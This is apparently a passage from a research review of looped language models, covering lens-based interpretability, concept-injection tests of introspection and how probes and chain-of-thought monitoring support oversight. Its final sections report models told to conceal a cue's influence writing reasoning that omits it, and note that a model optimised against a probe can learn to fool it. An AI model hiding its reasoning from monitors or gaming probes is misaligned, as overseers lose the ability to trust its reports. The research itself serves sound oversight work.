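Wang and Reid found further evidence by multiplying maps together. On any single prompt, the combined effect of two consecutive stretches of layers is the product of their maps, but multiplying maps averaged over prompts can give the wrong average effect. If both stretches multiply a signal by +1 on half of all prompts and by −1 on the other half, the combined effect is always +1, but each average is 0, and so is their product. Wang and Reid compared the product of the averages with the average for the whole route. The cosine was 0.94 to 1.00 when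 they divided Ouro at its loop ends, 0.69 to 0.95 for Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn. Ouro's loop ends seem to remove the correlation between how one loop and the next respond to a particular prompt, as a conversion into a standard form might.

Wang and Reid describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary, which is stronger than the evidence supports. Ouro is a carry loop, so loop 3 gets all its information from the states at the end of loop 2. Those states must contain either "Italy" in another form or enough of the riddle to work it out again. Later loops undo some edits made in loop 2, which favours the second possibility. The detailed test followed only one concept in one riddle, so it can't show how often this happens.

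### Huginn's reach of about two loops

Huginn has no supervised loop ends, and its loops pass the state on without turning it into words. With the prompt about the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" stayed readable almost to the last loop, but Wang and Reid needed a series of lenses to follow it that far:

| Lens aimed at the end of | Loops where "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| loop 4 | 2–3 |
| loop 8 | 7 |
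| loop 12 | 10–11 |
| the final output, after 16 loops | 14–15 |

The content was present throughout, but a state's average effect faded quickly. Within four or five loops, the maps from states inside the loop shrank to less than 0.06 on Wang and Reid's scale. Maps from the second prelude layer, which feeds the prompt to every loop, stayed between 0.54 and 0.77 at every distance.

"Tokyo" could persist because the state stores it or because each loop recomputes it from the prompt. To find out which, Wang and Reid weakened the copy of the prompt that Huginn receives in each loop. At 75 percent of normal strength, Huginn still predicted the original next word for at least seven of eight prompts. At 25 percent or less, it did so for none, even when they weakened the copy only in the last four of the 16 loops. When they removed the copy from loop 8 onward, the answer's median rank went from 11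 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

This would be surprising if the state simply stored the answer. However, Huginn was never trained without its prompt, so removing it might have disrupted the whole computation rather than just revealing that the state retains information only briefly.

Swapping the prompt avoids much of this problem because every loop still receives a normal input. Wang and Reid changed one word of the prompt partway through, using only three pairs of prompts. The final answer always matched the new prompt. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four.

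This result would be expected if the model settles at a fixed point determined by the prompt. Huginn starts from random noise, and training pushes it to reach the right answer from any starting state, so a half-finished calculation about another prompt would be just another starting state. Successive loops could then hold "Tokyo" in the same form because they keep solving the same problem, even though information carried only in the state lasts about two loops.

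Huginn is a weak control for Ouro because, unlike Ouro, it can rebuild its content from the prompt on every loop. Wang and Reid argue that looping alone can't explain why content is destroyed at Ouro's boundaries, since content persists in Huginn. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Huginn's access to the prompt from the effects of other differences between the two models.

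### How a shared direction and failed transport can both hold

Kirin's probes transfer fairly well between Ouro's loops, but Wang and Reid's maps fail to carry "Italy" between them. No study has run both tests on the same content, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. A probe compares the form of the content at the same layer on two loops, while a map traces a path from one loop to the other.

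A small example shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose one number in the state is positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one. At the end of each loop, the model rounds every positive number to +1 and every negative number to −1 before starting the next loop. A probe that checks the sign works equally well before and after the rounding. But changing 0.9 to 0.95 before the rounding doesn't change the result, so the derivative is zero and a Jacobian map shows nothing getting through. Turning a state into a word may act somewhat like rounding, because many slightly different states lead to the same word.

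In Wang and Reid's results, Ouro's maps to its loop ends are similar from loop to loop, so the lens directions for a given word should be similar too. "Italy" can therefore have much the same form in the middle of loops 2 and 3, even though no average linear map connects those two points.

The difference in content may also matter. Kirin's probes average over every token of a finished answer to read its overall quality, whereas "Italy" is a single concept in an unfinished calculation. The form in which quality is stored might change little at the end of a loop, while "Italy" needs converting. In practice, a probe trained on one of Ouro's later loops is reasonable to try first on the others, but a lens should target the end of the loop it reads.

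The next loop may treat two states differently even when a probe can read both in the same way. In Liang and colleagues' small models, an entity's name remained readable after later steps could no longer use it. In repeat experiments on other tasks and training runs, the attention heads involved and the number of steps per loop varied, but readable content and usable content remained distinct. In their re-read model, the state at each relation in the prompt also marks whether the model has already used that relation. Changing this mark affected which relation the model selected next.

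## Whether intermediate loops can serve as points of introspection

A probe might find the concept "bread" in a hidden state every time, while the model, when asked, replies that it notices nothing unusual.

Kirin calls the information in Ouro's states about how its reasoning will end "operational proto-introspection". It is "operational" because the definition depends only on what a probe can extract, and "proto" because nothing in the experiments shows that Ouro uses the information. Kirin says this is not yet introspection, and compares the probe to a stethoscope because it works from outside and may pick up things that the model itself can't access.

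Evidence of introspection has to come from the model's own reports, which are hard to trust. Models learn from human text, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model's fluent description of an inner state may have no connection to that state.

### The concept-injection test

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised a test in which the experimenter knows what the model ought to report, having put it there. For the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector v for the concept. The experimenter then adds it to the hidden state while the model handles a different prompt:

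h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the injection's strength. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's hidden state, and α = 4 adds one four times as long. A weak injection often has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model first said yes and then named the concept. The order matters because a model can also infer its state from its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then changed its answer.

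Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often than it did without the injections, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

A looped model looks like a good candidate for this test because the whole block receives its own output from the previous pass. In an ordinary transformer, layer 30 never receives its own output, so only the layers above it could detect an anomaly there. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that the extra passes would let a model continuously monitor the content of its own states. If so, the model should be able to report a concept injected in an early loop, because several passes remain to detect it.

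### Injecting concepts into each of Ouro's loops

Chen and colleagues tested this on Ouro with 50 concepts. To get each concept's vector, they took the hidden state 80 percent of the way through the layers and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They extracted vectors from runs of one to eight loops, then injected each vector at every loop of new runs, also of one to eight loops, and asked Ouro Lindsey's two questions. They ran 64 trials for each concept, and a larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged the replies.

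Their measure of detection corrects for false alarms:

adjusted detection = rate of "yes" with an injection − rate of "yes" without one

A model that outputs "yes" on 50 percent of injected trials and 40 percent of clean ones scores 10 points. Chen and colleagues separately measured how often the model's output named the right concept.

Adjusted detection tended to rise with the number of loops, and Ouro was more likely to detect a concept when it was injected close to the last loop. Naming the concept improved only when the injection was in the last loop itself. The conclusion depended much less on which loop a vector came from than on which loop received it. Concepts injected early did not become easier to report, as they would have under continuous monitoring.

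The naming result is less informative than the detection result because it could be explained without introspection. A vector for "bread" added near the top of the last loop passes through only a few more layers, so it may directly push the output towards the word "bread". A vector added in loop 1 would have to persist through all the remaining loops to have the same effect.

The detection result is more interesting but lacks a control. Subtracting false alarms corrects for how often Ouro answers yes without an injection, but an injection could make Ouro more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions, and Chen and colleagues describe no equivalent check.

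Ouro may also be a poor subject for the test. Lindsey found that base models, which have only been through pretraining, gave many false alarms and on balance showed no ability to detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary model OLMo-3.1-32B didn't gain this ability from supervised fine-tuning. It appeared only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The standard Ouro models are base models, and the Thinking versions came from supervised fine-tuning, so neither had preference training. This could explain weak detection overall, but not why the last loop should be better than the others.

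Chen and colleagues tested only one family of looped models and warn against treating its limits as flaws of looping in general. Better training objectives or changes to the architecture might give a different result.

### Three models and two kinds of report

Wang and Reid ran a related test on Ouro, Huginn and the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. They injected a concept unrelated to the prompt, using its Jacobian lens direction, and asked the model to name what it was thinking of. They recorded where the concept ranked among the possible next words. For "lightning", for example, the rank in Ouro improved from 7,524 without an injection to 8 with the strongest one.

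In a second test, called verbal report, they took a concept that the model had computed and was about to output, replaced its lens direction with that of another concept, and checked whether the new concept's word was among the top five.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concept injected: ranked first | 31% | 0 of 97 | none |
| Best or typical rank | median of 2 | none in the top 100 | best was 173 |
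| Rank of "lightning", before and after | 7,524 → 8 | 15,969 → 3,151 | 10,533 → 189 |
| Existing concept swapped: new word in the top five | 80% | 98% | 69% |

Huginn did best on the swaps but named none of the injected concepts. The injections did affect its output, since the median rank of the injected word improved from 40,666 to 16,258, but that is still far too low for the model to output the word.

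Wang and Reid attribute the difference to supervision. They think Huginn's random loop counts in training were enough to make existing content easy to redirect into words. They suggest that putting new content into words takes explicit supervision at every loop, which only Ouro had. They also found the same 31 percent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so fine-tuning on worked solutions neither created nor removed the ability.

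Three models can't establish that every-loop supervision explains Ouro's success. Ouro was the only one with that supervision and the only one that succeeded, so anything else unique to it would fit the results equally well. For instance, Ouro is the only carry loop of the three, whereas Huginn receives a clean copy of the prompt on every loop, which might erase a foreign concept. Qwen's failure shows that greater size isn't sufficient, but it is weak evidence about supervision because Qwen also has no loops. Wang and Reid acknowledge that their comparison confounds architecture with training recipe and scale.

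Other work shows that models don't always need supervision at every loop to report injected concepts. Gurnee and colleagues, whose experiments Wang and Reid were repeating, found that a standard transformer could report them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that the ordinary models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B could also name some injected concepts. Qwen3.6-27B's failure may therefore have more to do with the model, the prompt or the injection method than with the lack of a loss at intermediate layers.

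The two tests also differ in which tokens they change. The swaps change every token, including the last one, from which the model predicts its answer. The injections change only the tokens of the user's instruction, so their effect has to reach the last token through attention. Some of the gap between Huginn's 98 percent and its zero could therefore come from this longer route rather than from the difference between old and new content, especially in a model whose loop state retains a change for only about two loops.

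Ouro's 31 percent is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that naming improved only in the last loop. Wang and Reid's interventions on Ouro act on the middle layers of loops 2, 3 and 4 together, and they list no different set of loops for the injection test, so the last loop also received the concept. Their result shows that Ouro can name an injected concept when the injection continues through the last loop, but it doesn't show that an injection in loop 2 alone would be enough.

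### How later loops undo an early change

Wang and Reid's swap and removal experiments suggest why early injections might fail. They achieved the 38 percent swap success rate in Ouro by changing loops 2 to 4 together, but they also tried changing one loop at a time. The removal figures include only answers that were correct before the removal.

| Loops changed | Swap: answer changes to match | One direction removed: answer still correct | Ten directions removed: answer still correct |
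|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 71% | 0% |
| 2 only | 21% | 100% | 14% |
| 3 only | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 only | 25% | 76% | 0% |

They also tracked the original and new answers through the remaining loops when the swap was made only in loop 2. In failed trials, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, so the swap had clearly taken effect. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had dropped to 44 and the original answer was back in first place, because the later loops had recomputed it.

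Swaps in loop 4 alone failed for a different reason, since no later loop could undo them. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. In successful trials with all three loops changed, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294. Repeating the swap in each loop stops the original answer from recovering, but doubling the swap's strength across all three loops reduced the success rate to 7 percent.

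Removing a concept's single direction from loop 2 changed none of the 42 answers, so the later loops must have either restored what mattered or produced the answers without it. But when Wang and Reid removed the ten word directions that best reconstructed each state, only 6 of the 42 answers were correct. Removing ten random word directions from all three loops left 37 correct, so the loss of ten dimensions doesn't by itself explain the damage. The early loop contains information that the later loops depend on, and they can compensate for losing a small part of it but not a large part.

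This plausibly explains what Chen and colleagues found. They made a narrow change, adding a single vector, and nothing in the prompt supported the concept. If Ouro's later loops rebuild their content from what the state retains of the prompt, nothing would lead them to rebuild "bread". An injection in the last loop would avoid this because no loop follows it.

No one has tested that explanation directly, and some results don't clearly fit it. Swaps in loop 4 alone worked 25 percent of the time, hardly more often than the 21 percent for loop 2 alone, whereas Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage for the last loop. The difference between the tasks may account for this. A late swap has to displace an answer the model has already computed, but an injected thought has no existing answer to displace when the model names the concept. The results also varied by subject. For months, swaps in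 loop 2 alone never succeeded, compared with 16 successes for all three loops. For countries, they succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, almost as many as the 33 for all three loops, so some early changes evidently last.

Looped models don't always undo early changes either. In Massoli and colleagues' small model, replacing the current entity in loop 2 usually had a lasting effect. But that change covered 199 dimensions, far more than the single dimension of one word's direction. The model also had to carry each entity forward to find the next one, so it makes sense that later loops would use what they receive.

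Another obstacle to early introspection is that changes to Huginn's earlier loops have little effect on its answers. Changing only the last group of loops that a lens covers had the same effect as changing the last three groups, with 25 of 192 swaps succeeding in both cases. Changing only the second-to-last group succeeded 5 times. Deleting one direction from the last group left 17 of 28 answers correct. Deleting it from the group before left all 28 correct, and deleting ten directions from that earlier group left 27 correct. In Ouro, wide enough damage to an early loop can ruin the answer, but Huginn recovers from both narrow and wide damage, probably because it can read the prompt again.

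A loop that recalculates its result from the prompt would remove a foreign concept without detecting it, much as retyping a page from the original removes scribbles on the copy. These recoveries therefore don't establish that the model noticed the interference. Wang and Reid leave open whether the recalculation is a kind of self-correction or wasted computation.

### When a report counts as introspection

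Researchers disagree about what a model's report must show to count as introspection. Lindsey sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has just written. The report must also come from a representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not directly from an impulse to say "love".

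Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model steered towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the steering then produces "love". The report is accurate and depends on the model's state, but the model did not recognize that state at any point before the last word.

Wang and Reid's test is open to this objection because it asks the model to name what it is thinking of. Lindsey considers such questions weaker evidence, since an impulse to mention the concept is enough to answer them. The choice of vector makes the problem worse, because a word's Jacobian lens direction tends to raise that word's score by construction. Ouro's 31 percent therefore shows that injected content can reach the model's output as a word, but it isn't good evidence that the model recognises the content as its own thought.

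Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because the vector for "bread" doesn't obviously favour the word "yes". Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how the ordinary model Gemma3-27B answers this question. They found that some features of the hidden state respond soon after the injection, and that different concepts trigger different features. These features then suppress others in later layers that would otherwise make the model say no.

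They also tested whether the model detects concepts only because their vectors point towards "yes". If a single direction decided the answer, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and injected the difference between the two vectors, first with one sign and then with the other. The model detected the injection with both signs in 23.3 percent of the pairs.

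### What the model detects

Even if a model can detect an injected concept, it may not be able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection on trials without one. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections but named only 13.9 percent of the concepts correctly. When it named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, regardless of which concept had been injected.

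Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the middle and late layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also tended to come earlier in the reply than right ones. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and that the models name the right concept mostly because the injection continues to influence the words they produce. Chen and colleagues' results for Ouro look similar, with detection rising over several loops and naming improving only in the last loop.

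Some of the "yes" answers still come from bias. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, where it made this claim clearly more often about itself than about another model, it still said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Control questions like these would be especially useful for Ouro's last loop.

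In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that detecting something unusual isn't the same as monitoring one's own state. They added trials with no injection, in which they instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often labelled these trials as injections too. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

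They also argue that accuracy alone can never establish self-awareness. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became unusually large. It would detect many injections, and its output would depend on the model's internal state, but nobody would call it self-awareness. The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than this rule, but it could still be a general detector of disturbances.

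Other experiments suggest that models can distinguish an injection from text under some conditions. Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and found that Claude models could both name the concept when asked about their thoughts and copy the sentence correctly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three smaller models could identify which of ten positions had received an injection. All three did better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, but accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it. These results make it harder to dismiss detection as a reaction to odd input, but they don't refute Singh and colleagues, who used an instruction rather than a stray word.

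In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) designed a test that makes a simple output bias a less likely explanation for correct answers. They injected a concept into an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore identify the concept only from what remained in its stored attention information. It had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list of nine concepts, so a bias toward saying "death", for example, wouldn't help it choose the right digit.

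With the best of 24 prompts, the model's predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of log₂(9) = 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the kind of self-monitoring that Singh and colleagues require. The injected concept might persist in the stored information and make the matching item on the list stand out.

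Definitions of introspection from outside this dispute vary in strictness. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept as a minimal case a model correctly inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but reject a model's account of how it wrote a poem or story. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model to learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Ouro would have difficulty meeting that standard when judging answers, since Chen and colleagues' probes were more accurate than its own verdicts, though the probes also needed thousands of labelled examples.

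### A signal that the reply may hide

An early loop could also register an injection that leaves no trace in the finished reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap between the middle and final layers of their ordinary model. With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The logit lens showed a clear difference between injected and clean trials in the later middle layers, but this difference largely disappeared in the last two or three layers. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9 percent on injected trials, compared with less than 1 percent on clean trials.

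Training may hide the signal. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden state that makes the model refuse requests, on the theory that it had learned to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

Chen and colleagues judged only Ouro's written replies, so they would have missed a signal of this kind in its early loops. Ouro is unusually easy to check for one because the unembedding works at the end of every loop. After an injection in loop 1, a researcher could compare the scores of "yes" and "no" after each loop. A "yes" that rose in loop 2 and disappeared by loop 4 would mean the early loop had responded to the injection and later loops had suppressed that response. If "yes" never rose, the concept had probably faded before anything in the model responded to it.

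## Whether reading the loops helps people oversee a model

People who oversee a reasoning model can already read the text it writes before it answers. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring this text worked much better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. One reason, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. The same paper warns that this text doesn't fully show how a model reaches its answer. Reading the loops therefore helps with oversight if it reveals something the text leaves out, or if it can replace text that a model no longer writes.

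### Predicting mistakes before the answer

Kirin tested whether the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT give early warning of a wrong answer. The model answered 599 artificial logic questions four times each. Each question gives some facts and rules, then asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct.

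To keep finished answers out of the test, Kirin wrote a detector for stated answers and excluded every response it flagged. The 48-token limit was the longest at which at least 75 percent of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. Kirin set these rules before generating any data.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, meaning it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 75.8 percent of the time. Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the 48 tokens it wrote, reached 0.515, barely better than guessing. The test covered 412 responses, only 45 of them incorrect, so the gain of 0.243 has a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.129 to 0.365. The probe combined three layers from all four loops, so we can't tell from its score how much any single loop contributes.

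### How much of the signal is difficulty

The model makes more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe could predict mistakes by detecting difficulty, without detecting anything about the reasoning. Using only prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof gave an AUROC of 0.686 on the same responses.

Kirin then ran a second test on 1,164 new questions, with a stronger baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question. The baseline reached 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the hidden states to the baseline gained 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This gain varied slightly with how the software divided the questions for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions, and Kirin treats the result as unresolved. One of the six facts was the correct option. An overseer wouldn't know this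 for a new question, so the practical gain could be larger.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the baseline. This is decent evidence that the hidden states contain information about the response as well as the question.

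The probe may mostly detect that the model is about to answer too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response usually gave its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe correctly ranked 76 percent of the pairs where this happened, but only 52 percent of the rest. A warning that the model is about to answer too soon is useful, but it is much less than detecting a flaw in the argument.

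Kirin couldn't establish the same result elsewhere. On GSM8K, where Ouro-RLTT gets about 95 percent of its answers right, the probe ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs correctly. On the logic questions with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57 percent of 102 pairs correctly. Both results are compatible with chance. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is also hard to test, because fewer than half of its responses reached a final answer. In many responses, the model started by generating extra answer options instead of reasoning.

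### What the text and the prompt already show

A classifier trained on the visible text did about as well as the probe. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, an ordinary language model, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. DeBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.770 on the first set of questions and ranked 72 percent of the 73 pairs from the second set correctly. A simple classifier based on word and letter frequencies ranked 75 percent of those pairs correctly, so on this task the hidden states seem to add little information beyond the text.

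One result, however, favours the probe. Some responses gave more than one final answer, and Kirin had originally labelled each response by its last one. When Kirin relabelled the first set using the first final answer instead, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. That test had only 29 incorrect responses, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Another probe was trained to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong responses, it picked the correct option 70 percent of the time and the model's own choice only 17 percent. Most of the training responses were correct, so the probe could have learned to find the correct option from information about the question, rather than by detecting a right answer that the model then failed to give. When two responses to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each response's own option only 54 percent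 of the time, about as often as chance. It therefore gives an overseer little information about which option a particular response will end in.

Fatima found a more extreme case of a redundant probe in *When Depth Adds Nothing*. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop depth, but so did probes on the model before this training. Probes on the input embedding alone also reached 1.0, and a single bit recording whether the leak was present reached 0.99, so an overseer could have learned as much from the prompt.

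This kind of signal also does not require loops. Kirin's ranking probes worked on the ordinary transformer MiniCPM-2B too, and Kirin cites earlier studies in which probes on ordinary models predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed. Loops let researchers read the same layer repeatedly, which can show when the information becomes readable.

The early loops may still give an overseer a more reliable picture of the model's uncertainty than the final output does. Olszowiec and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as models predicted the next word of a prompt. In the two Thinking versions of Ouro, this error rose from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the last. The models ran two more loops than they were trained with, which may exaggerate the rise, and the test didn't cover the answers they write.

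### Using the signal

Kirin had the most success with abstention, which means declining to answer when a mistake seems likely. The model answered 70 percent of the logic questions. Its accuracy on them was 92.6 percent when they were selected using a probe on hidden states and surface features, compared with 88.4 percent using surface features alone. For every 1,000 questions, the model would answer 700 either way, but it would get about 52 wrong instead of 81.

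This probe read all the reasoning before the final-answer line, and by then many responses had already stated a conclusion. Once four responses to a question were available, the earlier, 48-token probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included their agreement, length and confidence, as well as the question's features. The earlier probe's main advantage is that it works before the model has finished writing.

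The probe also worked for choosing the best of four finished responses, but hidden states weren't clearly necessary. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the probe picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A rule using only surface features, such as length and whether there was a final-answer line, succeeded 35 times. Most of these groups of four included a response with no usable answer, which is easy to avoid. When Kirin used only groups in which every response had a usable answer, the probe succeeded on 27 of 32 questions and the surface rule on 24, a difference too small to show whether hidden states help.

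Kirin also tried using probes inside the loop. The software made several slightly altered copies of a hidden state, and a probe chose which copies continued through the remaining loops. But in 35 of the 48 tasks, every copy led to an equally good result, so the probe's choice made no difference.

Attempts to make the model produce better answers failed:

- **Steering.** Kirin added a direction to the hidden states, chosen in seven ways, but none consistently increased success.
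- **Branching.** On four tasks, sampling from altered copies of the state found a correct answer in 61 percent of cases, while the same number of ordinary samples did so in 75 percent.
- **Extra loops.** Using a probe to decide which questions got more loops was no better than assigning them at random.
- **Light training.** Kirin fine-tuned the model to associate a direction with correct answers. Adding that direction then changed success by 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

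These experiments were small, so they don't show that such control is impossible. Kirin's best guess is that training never connected the directions a probe reads with the outcomes they predict. Training could make that connection, but Kirin warns that a model optimised against a probe can learn to make it give wrong readings. The probe would then be less useful for oversight.

### Whether more loops make written reasoning less informative

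Looping could also affect oversight indirectly, by reducing what a model needs to write. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) write that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning compared with earlier models. They note that the cause could be greater capability or the looped design that Raschka and others had discussed. In October 2026, they tested the second explanation on open models.

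Each model answered questions with and without a cue. In five of the eight tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the written reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the cue and relied on it.

A model can mention a cue it didn't need, or need a cue it never mentions. The team therefore first estimated the share of correct answers that depended on the cue:

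R = [ P(correct with cue) − P(correct without cue) ] / P(correct with cue)

monitorability = P(monitor flags the cue, given a correct answer with it) / R, capped at 1

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time without the cue and 80 percent with it. Then R is 0.5, because at least half of the correct answers with the cue depend on it. If the monitor flags 30 percent of those correct answers, monitorability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent.

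The main experiment used the two Ouro Thinking models with four, six and eight loops. Some prompts included an instruction to hide the cue's influence. In these stress tests, monitorability on the logic, science and engineering tasks fell as the number of loops increased, while the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. The table gives the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking when the prompt included a direct instruction to conceal the cue.

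| Task | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so shorter reasoning can't explain these drops. Accuracy rose on science and fell on the other two tasks, so it doesn't provide a simple explanation either. Across all tasks, both models and both stress tests, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or length.

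In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops repeatedly used the user's guess as the target in its written reasoning. With six loops, it used the guess to check its work. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. Wang and colleagues found similar examples on the other two tasks where monitorability fell.

Ouro was trained with four loops, so this experiment compares normal operation with running the model beyond its training. The team excluded runs with two loops because the model often repeated itself, so the results don't show whether written reasoning becomes less informative as loops are added within the trained range. The declines appeared only when the model was told to conceal the cue, so the extra loops may have made it better at following that instruction. That would still matter to an overseer, but it differs from a general tendency to leave reasoning out.

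The team also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8 percent monitorability, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.2 to 79.3 percent. Without that instruction, it scored 81.4 percent, above all six. This is only modest evidence that looping is harmless, because the models differ in training data and ability and Nanbeige loops only twice. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and others. According to its title, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable in one setting.

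Outsiders often don't know how much step-by-step computation a commercial model's architecture lets it do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate this. It accompanies a proposal that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning.

### Training loops to be readable

Developers could instead train hidden states to decode into reasoning steps. Fan and colleagues did this with a method called LOTUS, which turns an ordinary language model into a looped one. It places 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. The model processes these positions repeatedly, with access to the question on every pass. After the last loop, training pushes the first block to decode into the first step of a reference solution, the second block into the second step, and so on:

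total loss = answer loss + λ × step loss

The step loss, weighted by λ, is higher when the unembedding gives the reference tokens less probability. An overseer can decode the steps even though the model doesn't have to write them when it answers. This arrangement spreads the steps across positions in the text instead of across loops, so the whole solution should be readable after the final loop.

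The team tested the method on GSM8K with a Llama 3.2 model of about 3 billion weights:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 71.5% |
| LOTUS, step loss after the last loop | 70.0% |
| LOTUS, step loss applied during the loops | 68.2% |
| Same loops, no step loss | 63.3% |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 38.3% |

LOTUS, with its readable states, scored 1.5 points lower than written reasoning but 6.7 points higher than the same looped design without the step loss. Training for readability therefore helped the looped model, at least on this task. LOTUS's reasoning phase was also 2.5 times faster than writing the steps out. When the reference solutions used full sentences instead of short equations, LOTUS scored 68.1 percent, written reasoning scored 68.4 percent, and the speedup rose to 6.9 times.

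The decoded steps were fairly accurate. The unembedding's top token matched the reference token 70.9 percent of the time, and the reference token was in the top five 85.8 percent of the time. The states also gave more probability to numbers from other valid solutions than to random numbers, so the model hadn't simply memorised one solution for each question.

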